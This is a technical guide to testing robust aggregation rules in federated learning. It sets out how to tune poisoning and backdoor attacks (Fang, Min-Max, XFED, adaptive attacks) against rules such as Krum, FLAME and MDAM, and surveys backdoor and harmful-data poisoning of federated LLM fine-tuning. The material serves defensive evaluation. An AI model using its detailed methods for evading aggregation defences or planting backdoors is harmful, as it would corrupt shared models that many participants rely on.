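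The unprotected mean would rank first in a test at either of the attack strengths the formula gives. At z = 10, the mean is by far the worst, while Krum rejects the attackers' updates and returns an honest one. The median and the trimmed mean never fall when one of their inputs rises, so an attacker can shift them most by sending values beyond every honest one. Against Krum, the attacker has to stay just below the strength at which its updates are rejected.

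Inner product manipulation has the same problem. If V equals the squared length of the honest average, Krum selects a malicious update when ε is below about 0.37. The plain mean reverses direction only when ε exceeds 38/12, or about 3.2. A tester who fixed ε at 1 would conclude that both rules withstand the attack. Krum's limit also changes during training, rising to about 3.3 once the squared length of the honest average has fallen to a tenth of V.

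Fixed strengths are nevertheless common enough to be worth checking for in a paper. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) sets the strength to 1 for A Little Is Enough and 1.1 for inner product manipulation. In that paper's notation, 1.1 means that attackers send −0.1 times the honest average, which corresponds to ε = 0.1. With 12 malicious clients out of 50, this attack shortens the plain mean to 74% of the honest average but doesn't change its direction.

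An attack at the wrong strength can improve the model's accuracy. Shejwalkar ran the A Little Is Enough attack against Krum on the Purchase shopping records and found that accuracy rose by 15.8 points, apparently because the small disturbance acted as a regulariser. An attack tailored to Krum lowered accuracy by 61.3 points, from 62.1% to the level of random guessing.

The software of González and colleagues can automatically search for the strength of two attacks, A Little Is Enough (as Opt-ALIE) and inner product manipulation (as Opt-IPM). The search considers one round at a time, so it may miss a lower strength that does more harm over a whole run. Even with this search, one attack is not enough. In their example with ten honest and two malicious clients and very uneven data, the trimmed mean did well under Opt-ALIE but poorly under two other attacks, which is why they report the worst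 result across all the attacks.

### Optimised attacks

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* treats the choice of malicious updates as an optimisation problem and attacks four robust methods this way. Researchers usually call the result the Fang attack, after the paper's first author. According to Shejwalkar, the attack on Krum stops at the first strength that the rule accepts, although the rule might also accept a stronger one. The Fang attack uses the same objective for Multi-Krum and Bulyan, which select updates differently.

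Shejwalkar describes a stronger family of attacks, first published with Amir Houmansadr in 2021. All malicious clients send m + γp, where m is the average of the honest updates, p is a harmful direction and γ is the strength. In the rule-specific versions, the attacker tries different values of γ against the server's aggregation rule to look for the most harmful one. Against Multi-Krum, for instance, the attacker looks for the largest γ at which the rule still selects every malicious update.

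Min-Max and Min-Sum are for attackers who don't know the aggregation rule. Min-Max uses the largest γ that keeps the malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances from the malicious update to the honest updates to the largest such sum for any honest client. Because this sum depends only on an update's distance from the honest average, the malicious update can be as far from that average as the most distant honest update, but no further.

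It makes sense to run both Min-Max and Min-Sum. Shejwalkar says that Min-Max searches a wider area than Min-Sum, but the opposite can happen. If eight honest clients send 0, a ninth sends 1 and the attacker pushes downwards, Min-Max can't go below 0, while Min-Sum reaches −0.78.

The table shows the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, when 10 of the 50 clients were malicious. All the attackers knew the honest clients' updates, but only the Fang and rule-specific attackers also knew the aggregation rule.

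| Rule | Accuracy without attack | A Little Is Enough | Fang | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Rule-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 9.9 | 21.8 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 43.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 20.5 | 12.6 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 36.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 33.8 | 12.3 | 35.5 | 44.5 | 45.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 22.8 | 15.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 | 45.8 |
| Median | 65.5% | 20.7 | 12.9 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 40.9 |

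Someone who tested Bulyan only with the Fang attack would report a loss of 12 points instead of 46. Small differences in the table are less reliable because each figure is an average of only three runs. Shejwalkar attributes one 3.9-point gap in favor of the less informed attacker to chance.

Choosing the direction p also requires a search. Shejwalkar tried pushing against the honest average, against the sign of each of its parameters, and against the standard deviation of each parameter. When the aggregation rule was Krum, pushing against the average reduced the Purchase model's accuracy to that of random guessing but raised accuracy on MNIST.

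Min-Max and Min-Sum can also fail when honest clients' updates differ a lot. On the FEMNIST handwriting data, Min-Max lowered accuracy under Krum by only 0.1 points, while the rule-specific attack lowered it by 30. A few distant honest updates loosen Min-Max's distance limit so much that the malicious updates end up far enough away for Krum to discard them easily. A good score against Min-Max on uneven data is therefore weak evidence that Krum is safe.

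### Copying honest clients and pushing the same way

In the mimic attack of Karimireddy and colleagues, all the malicious clients send exact copies of one honest client's update. This gives that client's data extra weight, so a rule that tends to ignore minorities ignores them even more. A small share of malicious clients was enough to do damage, but only when the honest clients had different data. As a control, a tester can run the attack on evenly mixed data, where it should have almost no effect. The damage also depends on which client is copied, and the paper gives a method for picking one that makes the attack harmful.

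Attacks can also be more effective when they push in the same direction every round. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) reports that previous attacks partly cancel out because their direction changes between rounds. In the earlier ten-client example, a constant push of 0.025 per round added up to 2.5 over 100 rounds. If the direction were random each round, the total would typically be about 0.25.

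The PoisonedFL attack keeps its direction constant from round to round and requires no knowledge of honest clients' data, their updates or the defence. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 with 20% fake clients. It lowered accuracy by 38 points under the median and 51 under the trimmed mean, but by only 3.5 under Multi-Krum. Keeping the direction constant seems to matter most against rules that let every client have a small influence in each round.

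Yue and colleagues describe an attack on systems with worker momentum, called relocated orthogonal perturbation. The attackers estimate the momentum of the whole federation and send a vector at a chosen angle to it, such as a right angle. This update does not directly oppose the others, so it may be harder to spot than a reversed one.

### Backdoors

An attack that plants a backdoor needs updates that both teach the model the attacker's chosen response and get past the rule. Four published ideas probe different parts of a defence:

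- In model replacement, the attacker trains a backdoored model and enlarges the update so that it outweighs the honest ones, which nearly cancel out late in training. With equal weights, a lone attacker among 50 clients has to enlarge it about 50 times. This mainly tests limits on length.
- Distributed-trigger attacks, such as DBA, split the trigger among the malicious clients. The whole trigger appears only when the attacker uses the finished model. This tests a rule's ability to spot several mild deviations.
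- Rare-input attacks, such as EdgeCase, add no trigger. They use natural inputs, for example cars in front of a striped background, and test how a rule copes when honest updates do little to correct the error.
- Neurotoxin aims for durability. It changes mainly the parameters that honest updates hardly touch, so later rounds are less likely to erase the backdoor.

A Little Is Enough also has a backdoor version. The attackers look for a backdoored update within the range μ ± zσ instead of sending one at its edge, and Baruch and colleagues planted backdoors in MNIST and CIFAR-10 models this way without lowering ordinary accuracy. A test should include at least one backdoor attacker whose updates stay within the rule's limits, because plain model replacement sends updates so large that norm clipping alone can defeat it.

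### Building an adaptive test

An adaptive attack starts from the rule's acceptance condition, which describes what an update must look like to affect the output. The tester writes this condition as an inequality and maximises the damage subject to it. The examples below include two newer rules. FLAME shortens long updates to the median length, groups the updates by direction and averages the largest group. Minimum-diameter averaging with momentum (MDAM) averages the n − f momentum vectors that lie closest together.

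| Rule | Condition on the malicious update | Damage to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | it has the lowest score | its distance from the honest average |
| Trimmed mean | none, since extreme values change what the rule trims | shift of the output |
| Norm clipping | length at most τ | push against the honest average |
| FLAME | length within the limit, and an angle to honest updates no larger than theirs to one another | backdoor success |
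| MDAM | no further from honest updates than they are from one another | backdoor success |

The tester uses a short search to tune each malicious update. For an untargeted attack, the tester starts at the honest average and moves the update in a harmful direction until the rule stops accepting it. For a backdoor, the tester starts at the backdoored update and moves it towards the honest average until the rule accepts it. If the backdoored update is at distance 10 from the average and the rule accepts anything within 4, the tester moves it 60% of the way to the average, which preserves 40% of its original difference from the average.

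Halving the step in attack strength after each trial quickly finds the boundary between attacks the rule accepts and those it rejects. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) needed at most five trials in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*. Halving works only if there is a single boundary. If a rule might reject a medium-strength attack and accept a stronger one, testing a grid of strengths is safer.

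The trials should include everything the server does, such as clipping and mixing. Shejwalkar found that resampling, a way of mixing updates before aggregation, made existing rules much less robust to his attacks because it spread malicious content across more of the rule's inputs. The tester should also record how many malicious updates the rule actually used in each round. Without that record, the tester can't tell whether a small loss means that the rule is strong or that the search failed.

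### What adaptive attacks did to newer rules

Yang and colleagues applied this method to several defences that had withstood earlier attacks. The table shows how often their backdoor worked on CIFAR-10 when the attackers knew the aggregation rule and the honest updates, compared with an existing distributed-trigger attack.

| Malicious share | FLAME, distributed trigger | FLAME, adaptive | MDAM, distributed trigger | MDAM, adaptive |
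|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 75% | 3% | 14% |
| 10% | 18% | 79% | 3% | 67% |
| 20% | 27% | 79% | 5% | 81% |

Under the adaptive attack, ordinary accuracy stayed within about one point of its level without an attack. Against FLAME, the attack succeeded 65% of the time with only 2% malicious clients. MDAM withstood a larger share. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the adaptive backdoor worked 1% of the time with 10% malicious clients and 99% of the time with 20%, so testing only up to 10% would have missed the failure.

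The study also attacks a rule it calls centred clipping, but the rule's formula measures length from zero, which makes it norm clipping. With τ = 10, the attack reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 66% to 45% when 5% of clients were malicious, and to 11%, which is close to guessing, when 10% were. With 10% malicious clients, accuracy was 65% under the Fang attack and 49% under A Little Is Enough.

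The earlier arithmetic for length limits can explain such a collapse. If honest updates all have length 1 and point the same way, and malicious updates have length 10 and point the opposite way, then 5% malicious clients reduce the average to 0.45 and 10% reverse it to −0.1. Attackers don't need to know the limit τ. In one run they aimed for a length of 1,000, the server shortened their updates to 10, and accuracy still fell to 9%.

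A smaller τ gave better protection but lowered accuracy by an amount that depended on the task. With τ = 0.1, the Fashion-MNIST model reached 81% accuracy without an attack and at least 73% with 20% malicious clients. The CIFAR-10 model reached only 12% without an attack, so its resistance to attacks is meaningless.

### Do these attackers know too much?

Many of these attackers know every honest update, and some also know the aggregation rule. Shejwalkar concedes that an attacker who knows both has limited practical significance. Mouri and colleagues add that the attackers would have to coordinate. If 20% of a million phones were attackers, 200,000 devices would have to exchange messages, probably through a central server that a firewall could detect. A rule might therefore fail the test and still be safe in practice.

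Many aggregation rules are said to withstand an attacker who knows everything, so testing them against one is a fair check of that claim. It also gives the operator an upper estimate of the damage. A stronger reason for the test is that attackers often do almost as well with less knowledge. When Shejwalkar's rule-specific attackers had to estimate the honest average from their own data, the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 43.6 to 43.1 points for Krum and from 45.8 to 45.0 for the trimmed mean. For Bulyan, however, it fell from 45.6 to 34.6.

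Those clients all had similar data, which made the estimate easy. On FEMNIST, where clients differ, the loss under Krum fell from 30.0 points to 2.9 when the attacker did not know the honest updates, but the loss under Multi-Krum was still 57.1. The objection is therefore partly valid where clients differ, and a tester should run the attack both with and without that knowledge.

XFED, an attack Mouri and colleagues published in April 2026, needs almost no knowledge of the system. Each malicious client works alone, without communicating with the others or knowing the aggregation rule. It trains normally, then pushes its update in the opposite direction. It bases the size of the push on how much the global model changed between past rounds, assuming that honest clients differ from one another by a similar amount. Honest updates tend to point roughly the same way, so the reversed updates do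 too, and the attackers don't need to coordinate.

With 20% malicious clients on MNIST, XFED lowered accuracy by 79 to 81 points under the recent defences FLAME, SignGuard, FreqFed and clipped clustering. Accuracy fell much less under the older rules, by 12 points under the median, 15 under the trimmed mean and 12.5 under Multi-Krum. FLTrust, which relies on a trusted dataset at the server, limited the loss to 7 points on MNIST and 9 on CIFAR-10.

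Mouri and colleagues claim that XFED outperforms six existing attacks, but in their own CIFAR-10 results, PoisonedFL did more damage than XFED under the median (38 points against 26), and A Little Is Enough did slightly more under Multi-Krum. XFED is therefore a useful addition to a set of attacks, but not a substitute for one. Most of the tests also assume that 20% of clients are malicious, which is open to dispute. In a four-hospital federation, though, a single hospital attacking alone fits XFED's attacker model.

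### A minimum set of attacks

A reasonable minimum covers each of the main weaknesses and leaves no strength at its default.

| Attack | How to set it | Weakness it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sign flipping | strong enough to ruin the plain mean | bugs and wrong settings |
| A Little Is Enough | search z for each rule | small shifts in every parameter |
| Inner product manipulation | search ε, including values below and above 1 | output that points the wrong way |
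| Min-Max and Min-Sum | search γ in several directions | filters based on distance |
| Mimic | copy several different clients in turn | neglect of honest minorities |
| Constant direction, as in PoisonedFL | search the strength and keep the direction fixed | slow drift over many rounds |
| XFED | try several scales | attackers with little knowledge |
| Adaptive attack | maximise damage within the acceptance condition | the rule's own loophole |
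| Rare-input backdoor | shrink it until the rule accepts it | harm that ordinary accuracy hides |

An operator who cares only about backdoors can drop some untargeted attacks, and one who expects a single malicious client can drop distributed triggers. Yue and colleagues warn that attackers may also split into groups, send decoys or switch methods between rounds. One run should therefore combine an untargeted attack with a backdoor, if time allows.

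Several signs suggest that a set of attacks is too weak:

- The plain mean survives all of them.
- Accuracy rises under an attack.
- The value of z in A Little Is Enough is zero, or the report doesn't state it.
- The most harmful strength lies at the end of the range that the tester searched, so a wider search might find a worse one.
- A rule that filters updates discards every malicious one at every strength. The tester has then probably not found the boundary of what the rule accepts.
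- The attack designed for this particular rule does less damage than Min-Max.
- The rule still appears to work when half or more of the clients are malicious. No rule that relies on the updates alone can guarantee that, so a stronger attack must exist.

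## Setting up the training runs

Testing a defence against a strong attack still gives a misleading result if the training run is too easy to protect. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers that propose defences for federated learning and found six common pitfalls in how the papers test them.

| Choice | Pitfall | Share of the 50 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | using only MNIST | about 30% |
| Split among clients | giving all clients similar data | about 50% |
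| Training algorithm | using FedSGD, which converges slowly | about 40% |
| Scale | leaving out cross-device federations | 76% |
| Attack | relying on simple attacks such as label flipping | about 40% |
| Measurement | reporting only the global model's accuracy | 96% |

The first figure looks too high. Only six of the 50 works in the paper's own list (12%) use MNIST alone, although most of the others include it.

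Khan and colleagues then re-tested three defences, usually with 20% malicious clients. The first was the trimmed mean. The second, FLDetector, looks for clients whose updates don't follow from their earlier ones. It predicts client k's next update as

ûₖ(t) = uₖ(t−1) + H · (wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

where H estimates how gradients change as the global model w moves. The server removes the group of clients whose updates differ most from the predictions over several rounds, then restarts training. The third defence, FedRecover, repairs a model after an attack. It repeats the training without the malicious clients, but estimates most of the honest updates from stored records and asks clients for exact ones only in some rounds.

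### Dataset

Testing only on MNIST would have missed weaknesses in three defenses. Under the Fang attack, the trimmed mean lost less than one point of accuracy on MNIST but up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. (Another passage in the paper puts the MNIST loss at two points, from 98% to 96%.) FLDetector found every attacker on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, even after the researchers added noise to the images or labels, but missed every attacker on FEMNIST. FedRecover raised an MNIST model's accuracy from 80% to 91%, one point below its accuracy before the attack, but ended 11 points short on FEMNIST and 19 points short on CIFAR-10.

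Khan and colleagues explain that honest updates lie close together on an easy task, so a malicious update is hard to disguise. But their tests differed in more than the dataset. The CIFAR-10 runs used a larger network than the MNIST runs, and the FEMNIST runs used 300 clients instead of 100. MNIST isn't always easy either. In the earlier test by Allouah and colleagues, with very uneven data, the worst attack reduced the trimmed mean's accuracy on MNIST to 27%.

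A dataset can also be too hard. In *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025), training with the trimmed mean reached less than 55% accuracy in some settings even without an attack, which left little room to measure damage. A useful dataset resembles the operator's own data, allows good accuracy without an attack, and shows clear damage when training with the plain mean is attacked. MNIST is still useful for finding bugs because the runs are quick.

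### Splitting the data among clients

Some datasets have a natural split across clients, such as FEMNIST's split by writer. CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST have none, so the tester has to divide the images artificially.

The most common way to make an uneven split uses the Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to one. For each class, the tester draws one share per client and hands out the images in those proportions. The parameter α controls how uneven the shares are. With P clients, their standard deviation relative to their average is

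√((P − 1) / (Pα + 1))

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. Splitting each class among 100 clients in Dirichlet(α) proportions gives each client 50 images of that class on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 for α = 100, 70 for α = 0.5 and 150 for α = 0.1. At α = 0.1, most clients get hardly any images of a given class and a few get hundreds. Some software instead draws a mix of classes for each client and gives every client the same number of images. The same α then splits the data differently, so a report should state the method.

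Fang and colleagues introduced a method for splitting the data among clients along with their attack. With ten classes, the tester divides the clients into ten groups and sends each image of class i to group i with probability b, or to each of the other nine groups with probability (1 − b)/9. The tester then distributes each group's images among its clients at random. If b is 0.1, all clients have similar data. If b is 0.5, a CIFAR-10 client with 500 images has about 250 from its group's main class and about 28 from each of the other nine.

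When the group method is used with 100 clients, each client has about nine others with nearly the same mix of data. Clients also hold similar amounts of data and, unless b is very high, have examples of every class. Khan and colleagues found that Dirichlet splits look more like real federated datasets, where clients hold widely different amounts of data and often lack some classes.

The choice of split made a large difference to the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST:

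| Split | No attack | Fang attack |
|---|---|---|
| Groups, b = 0.1 (even) | 89% | 84% |
| Groups, b = 0.9 (very uneven) | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 88% | 80% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 (very uneven) | 86% | 59% |

With the last split, Shejwalkar's optimised attack lowered accuracy further, to 51%. The two very uneven splits aren't matched in difficulty, because b and α measure different things. Still, the Dirichlet split gave higher accuracy without an attack and lost three times as many points when attacked. A tester therefore can't use attack-free accuracy to judge how much an attack can lower accuracy on a given split.

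A sensible plan includes one fairly even split and one very uneven one, plus the natural split if there is one. For a small federation, copying the members' real dataset sizes and class mixes can work better, because no commonly used value of α would reliably produce a case like the one Malkani studied, where one centre holds more than half of the images.

### Model and training algorithm

The 2025 study of local differential privacy also found that Multi-Krum protects simple datasets and models more reliably than difficult ones. The HiDRA attack showed that the error of some rules grows with the number of parameters. The final runs should therefore use the real model, or the largest similar one that the tester can run.

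Khan and colleagues recommend FedAvg over FedSGD because training finishes sooner and gives attackers less time. On MNIST, the original FedRecover paper trained with FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, and the Fang attack reduced accuracy from 96% to 81%. With FedAvg, Khan and colleagues needed only 50 rounds, and the same attack reduced accuracy from 98% to 96%. This agrees with Allouah and colleagues' earlier result on local steps.

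But Chai and colleagues note that FedAvg can end up less accurate than FedSGD, because long local training on uneven data pulls the global model away from the best solution. FedAvg also made FLDetector worse at finding attackers when Khan and colleagues tested it against an adaptive attack. The malicious clients sent the update that FLDetector would predict, plus a disturbance about as large as its usual prediction error. With 20% malicious clients on Fashion-MNIST, FLDetector missed 30% of the attackers under FedSGD and all of them under FedAvg. But it wrongly removed 62% of honest clients under FedSGD and only 6% under FedAvg.

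The best training algorithm for the test is the one the operator will use, with the same number of local steps. Testing under FedSGD may make an aggregation rule look too weak and a detector look too strong.

### Number of clients

Two aggregation rules can be indistinguishable when a federation has few clients. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested rules for a model that predicts when aircraft engines will fail. With four clients, the trimmed mean and the median gave identical results, consistent with the earlier arithmetic. With six clients and a coordinated attack, the typical prediction error was 37.3 under the median and 84.0 under the trimmed mean. The results would have been identical again if the trimmed mean had dropped two values at each end, so it must have dropped fewer, which is too few if two clients collude.

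In very large federations, even a small percentage of malicious clients can mean thousands of compromised devices. Khan and colleagues simulated such a federation with StackOverflow, a dataset of posts from a programming website, in which 342,477 users serve as clients and the server samples 50 per round for 1,500 rounds. The Fang attack did serious damage with 20% malicious clients, but an attacker would have to compromise almost 70,000 devices to reach that share. The plain mean was unharmed when the share was small, though the paper gives the limit as 5% in one sentence and 2% in another.

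This result doesn't show that the plain mean is safe at those shares. If 2% of clients are malicious, about 64% of rounds include at least one, and a single client can move the mean arbitrarily far. The attack apparently didn't do this. A harsher test, with one enormous malicious update, would have been very easy to run.

The number of clients also limits which defences a tester can include. Khan and colleagues consider FLDetector and FedRecover incompatible with cross-device federations, because both need each client's past updates.

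### Number of rounds

To set the number of rounds, the tester can train without an attack until accuracy stops rising, then use the same number under attack. An attack that adds a small error in every round may look harmless if the runs are too short. If the training algorithm is needlessly slow, the attack gets more rounds than it would in practice.

Experiments should also compare every defence with a simple alternative that uses the same number of communication rounds. FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy when clients sent exact updates in a fifth of the rounds, or 40 rounds. Khan and colleagues trained a new model with only honest clients for 40 rounds and reached about 80%. FedRecover also had to store every earlier update, which took about 200 GB for a slow MNIST run.

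### Tuning every rule fairly

Most rules have their own settings, and the right values may depend on the test. In *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025), for instance, the share of updates that the trimmed mean discards varies between experiments. If researchers tune their new rule carefully and leave the others at default values, any difference in results may come from the tuning. Even the learning rate can matter a lot. Khan and colleagues couldn't reproduce FedRecover's published accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with the published learning rate and had to use one ten times higher.

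A fair test uses the same number of tuning runs for every rule. With 12 runs per rule, the runs for the median could cover 12 learning rates, because it has no other settings, while those for norm clipping could cover four values of τ with three learning rates each.

The tester can't choose settings by attack-free accuracy alone, because that would favour a τ so large that norm clipping never shortens an update, and a trimmed mean that trims nothing. Both rules would then be the same as the plain mean. The tester could instead decide how much accuracy the operator would give up for protection, say one percentage point, and choose the strictest setting within that limit. Another option is to tune against one attack and test against different ones.

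Either way, the tester should fix the settings before the attacked runs begin. The attacker then searches for the attack strength that works best against those settings, as a real attacker who knows the rule could. If the tester adjusts τ again after seeing each attack, the results apply to a server that knows which attack is coming.

Tuning also needs data. Khan and colleagues pooled validation data from all the clients, which a real server usually can't do. It would have to use a small dataset of its own or rely on accuracy reports from clients, which malicious clients could falsify.

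The assumed number of attackers, f, needs special care because researchers often set it to the true number. *PoCQ* (2026), for instance, does this for two of its baselines, Krum and the trimmed mean. This favors the older rules in the comparison, but it doesn't show how well they would perform if f were wrong.

A better test fixes the assumed f and varies the actual f. With 20 clients and an assumed f of 4, the tester could use one, two, four and six malicious clients, along with an attack-free run. The attack-free run shows how much the defense itself degrades the model, and the run with six shows what happens when the assumed f is too low. For example, a trimmed mean with b = 4 could let in two of the six malicious updates. The tester would never see this failure if b rose with the number of attackers.

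### Seeds

A seed is the starting number for a program's random choices. In a federated test, it can determine how the tester splits the data, which clients are malicious, which clients the server samples and what the model's initial weights are. Any of these can change the result.

The aircraft-engine study found that Krum's results under untargeted attacks varied widely from seed to seed, more than those of the trimmed mean or median. Under a backdoor attack, Krum was much more consistent. The other two rules also had wide ranges. Their average error was 25.26 ± 9.01 at one attack strength and 25.76 ± 8.72 at another, so the small difference between the averages is not meaningful.

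Five seeds are a reasonable minimum, but they are too few to distinguish rules that perform similarly. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of two points, two rules have to differ by about three points before the difference is clearly more than chance.

Using the same seeds for every rule makes the comparison more precise, because all the rules then face the same data split and the same malicious clients. In a federation of four hospitals with one attacker, the tester can make each hospital malicious in turn instead of picking the attacker at random. This takes only four runs and shows which hospital could do the most harm.

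### A budget for the runs

These choices multiply quickly. A test with 8 rules, 6 attacks, 4 attacker shares, 3 splits and 5 seeds takes

8 × 6 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 2,880 runs.

At two hours per run, one graphics processor would need 240 days to complete the runs with attacks. Attack-free training adds 120 runs (8 rules × 3 splits × 5 seeds), and tuning adds another 288 (12 for each combination of rule and split).

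The number of attacks per rule is the first thing to cut. An attacker will choose the attack that works best, so an exact score for the fourth-best attack is of little use. The tester can run all six attacks against all eight rules at the highest attacker share, on the most uneven data split and with two seeds, which takes 96 runs. Keeping only the two most harmful attacks for each rule then reduces the main test from 2,880 runs to 960.

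The next thing to cut is the middle split, which reduces the main test to 640 runs. If the first 96 runs also show that some rules are clearly worse than others, the tester can drop half the rules, leaving 320 runs. Before any training starts, the tester can also drop a rule if the federation has too few clients for the rule's guarantee, or if the rule duplicates another at this federation size.

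These shortcuts could miss a harmful attack. Min-Max, for example, did little harm to Krum on FEMNIST's uneven data but worked on more even data. For the four remaining rules, testing each discarded attack once more, on the more even split, would take only 16 runs and would reveal any large reversal in which attacks do the most harm. The final runs should also use new seeds, because the two chosen attacks may have looked especially harmful by luck.

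The number of random seeds should be the last thing to cut. The plain mean, the attack-free runs and the adaptive attack also have to stay, because the other results are hard to interpret without them.

### Language models with low-rank adapters

Federated training of large language models usually trains only a small set of added weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The model then uses W + BA, usually with a fixed scaling factor on BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 8, B and A contain 65,536 numbers together, compared with 16.8 million in W. These small updates take little bandwidth to send, but they complicate aggregation.

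Many servers average the B matrices and the A matrices separately, which generally gives a different result from averaging the clients' changes to the model. Suppose each matrix is a single number. One client has B = 1 and A = 1, and another has B = 3 and A = 3. Their changes are the products, 1 and 9, which average 5. But the average B and the average A are both 2, so the server gets 4.

*Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) writes out the reason. Multiplying the two averages combines every client's B with every other client's A, which produces products that no client trained. The gap between the right answer and the server's answer is

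(1/m) · Σᵢ (Bᵢ − B̄)(Aᵢ − Ā)

where m is the number of clients and the bars mark averages. In the example, this is 1. The gap disappears if the clients agree and can grow as they differ. According to *CFLoRA* (2026), it also compounds over rounds and may grow with the number of local steps, which is a drawback of the long local training that FedAvg uses. A tester who sees poor accuracy with honest clients may therefore blame the aggregation rule for an error that the adapters cause.

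There are several ways to reduce the gap:

- The server can average the products and then compress the result back to rank r, as in *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026). The compression is only approximate, because the average of N products can have rank up to N·r.
- *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) averages the factors separately and adds the missing part to the frozen weights, which makes the result exact.
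- Clients can train only one factor at a time. If they all share the same A, averaging B gives the right product. *ADF-LoRA* (2025) points out that this works when a server keeps the clients in step, but not when clients exchange models only with their neighbours.

The result of a robust rule can also depend on whether it is applied to the factors or to their products. Suppose three clients have B and A equal to 1 and 3, 2 and 2, and 3 and 1. The median B and the median A are both 2, which gives a product of 4, but the three products are 3, 4 and 3, so their median is 3. Krum avoids this problem because it returns one client's complete pair, but its distances can still be misleading when they are computed from the factors. A client with B = 1 and A = 1 makes the same change to the model as one with B = 2 and A = 0.5, even though their factors differ.

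Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that a server that checks the adapter factors A and B only separately can miss harm that appears in their product. A test report should therefore state the rank, which layers have adapters, whether the rule judges factors or products, and which of the two the server combines.

### What tests on adapters have found

Recent tests give conflicting results on how well the usual rules protect adapters. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, while malicious clients trained on harmful examples. The table shows safety scores based on patterns in the model's answers to harmful requests; higher scores are safer. Each column is for a different source of the honest clients' data.

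| Rule | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, no malicious clients | 90.8 | 84.8 |
| Mean, 30% malicious | 51.7 | 49.4 |
| Multi-Krum, 30% malicious | 60.2 | 46.0 |
| Trimmed mean, 30% malicious | 51.5 | 47.5 |
| DnC, 30% malicious | 60.0 | 48.7 |
| FLAME, 30% malicious | 52.5 | 43.5 |

The robust rules did little better than the mean on the first dataset and slightly worse on the second. The best version of the researchers' defence scored 91.9 on the first dataset, and another version scored 82.1 on the second. The defence uses a classifier that they trained beforehand on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates, so it had information that the other rules lacked. The comparison shows that honest and malicious updates differ in a detectable way, but not that the classifier would detect an unfamiliar attack.

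Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, had more success with Krum. They used Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B with ten clients, adapters of rank 4 and 100 rounds. All the clients were honest, but some had unknowingly collected backdoored training data. With no defence and 10% of each affected client's examples poisoned, the attack success rate rose from under 1% with one affected client to over 60% with four. Krum and another filter, FreqFed, kept the rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients were affected, but lowered ordinary accuracy by one to two points. Beyond that point, every defence failed.

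The abstract calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, but the results support that claim only when most clients have poisoned data. The failure also isn't specific to language models, since it begins at the one-half limit that applies to every such rule. Krum succeeded, but the clients had similar data and nobody adapted the poisoned updates to get past it.

The two studies use different attacks, measures and shares of malicious or affected clients, so their results don't establish whether Krum is generally better than Multi-Krum on adapters. Running both rules on the same attacks and data splits would allow a direct comparison.

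Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, kept everything the same except the rule. They fine-tuned two smaller models, with about 0.5 and 1.2 billion parameters, to sort news stories and questions by topic. On the questions, the smaller model's accuracy over 50 rounds averaged 54.1% with Multi-Krum, 56.5% with FLTrust, 60.4% with FoolsGold and 61.1% with the researchers' own method. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are unusually alike. The researchers' method rebuilds the product BA to assess each client but averages B and A separately, so the averaging error remains.

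The main comparison leaves out the plain mean and training without an attack, so it can rank the four methods but can't show how much damage the attack did or how much any method prevented. Two more sets of runs for each model and dataset, one with the plain mean under attack and one without an attack, would provide these baselines. With models this small, the extra runs would take little compute compared with the rest of the test. The comparison also averages accuracy over all 50 rounds, which favors a rule that learns quickly even if another catches up by the end.

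## Measuring damage and separating its causes

During training, the tester usually measures the global model's accuracy every round or every few rounds. To judge the aggregation rule, the tester has to choose which measurements to report and what to compare them with. The table defines the usual metrics. A clean run is one without malicious clients.

| Metric | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
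| Accuracy under attack | share of ordinary test inputs that the attacked model gets right | whether the model was any good without the attack |
| Accuracy lost | accuracy of a clean run minus accuracy under attack | a poor clean run, which leaves little to lose |
| Attack success rate | share of the attacker's chosen inputs that get the attacker's output | damage to ordinary accuracy |
| Clean cost of a defence | clean accuracy with the plain mean minus clean accuracy with the rule | which clients bear the cost |
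| False positive rate | share of honest clients that a filter rejects | how valuable the rejected data were |
| False negative rate | share of malicious clients that a filter accepts | how much harm the accepted updates do |
| Worst-client accuracy | lowest accuracy on any honest client's own test data | chance errors in small test sets |
| Per-class accuracy | accuracy on each class separately | differences between clients |

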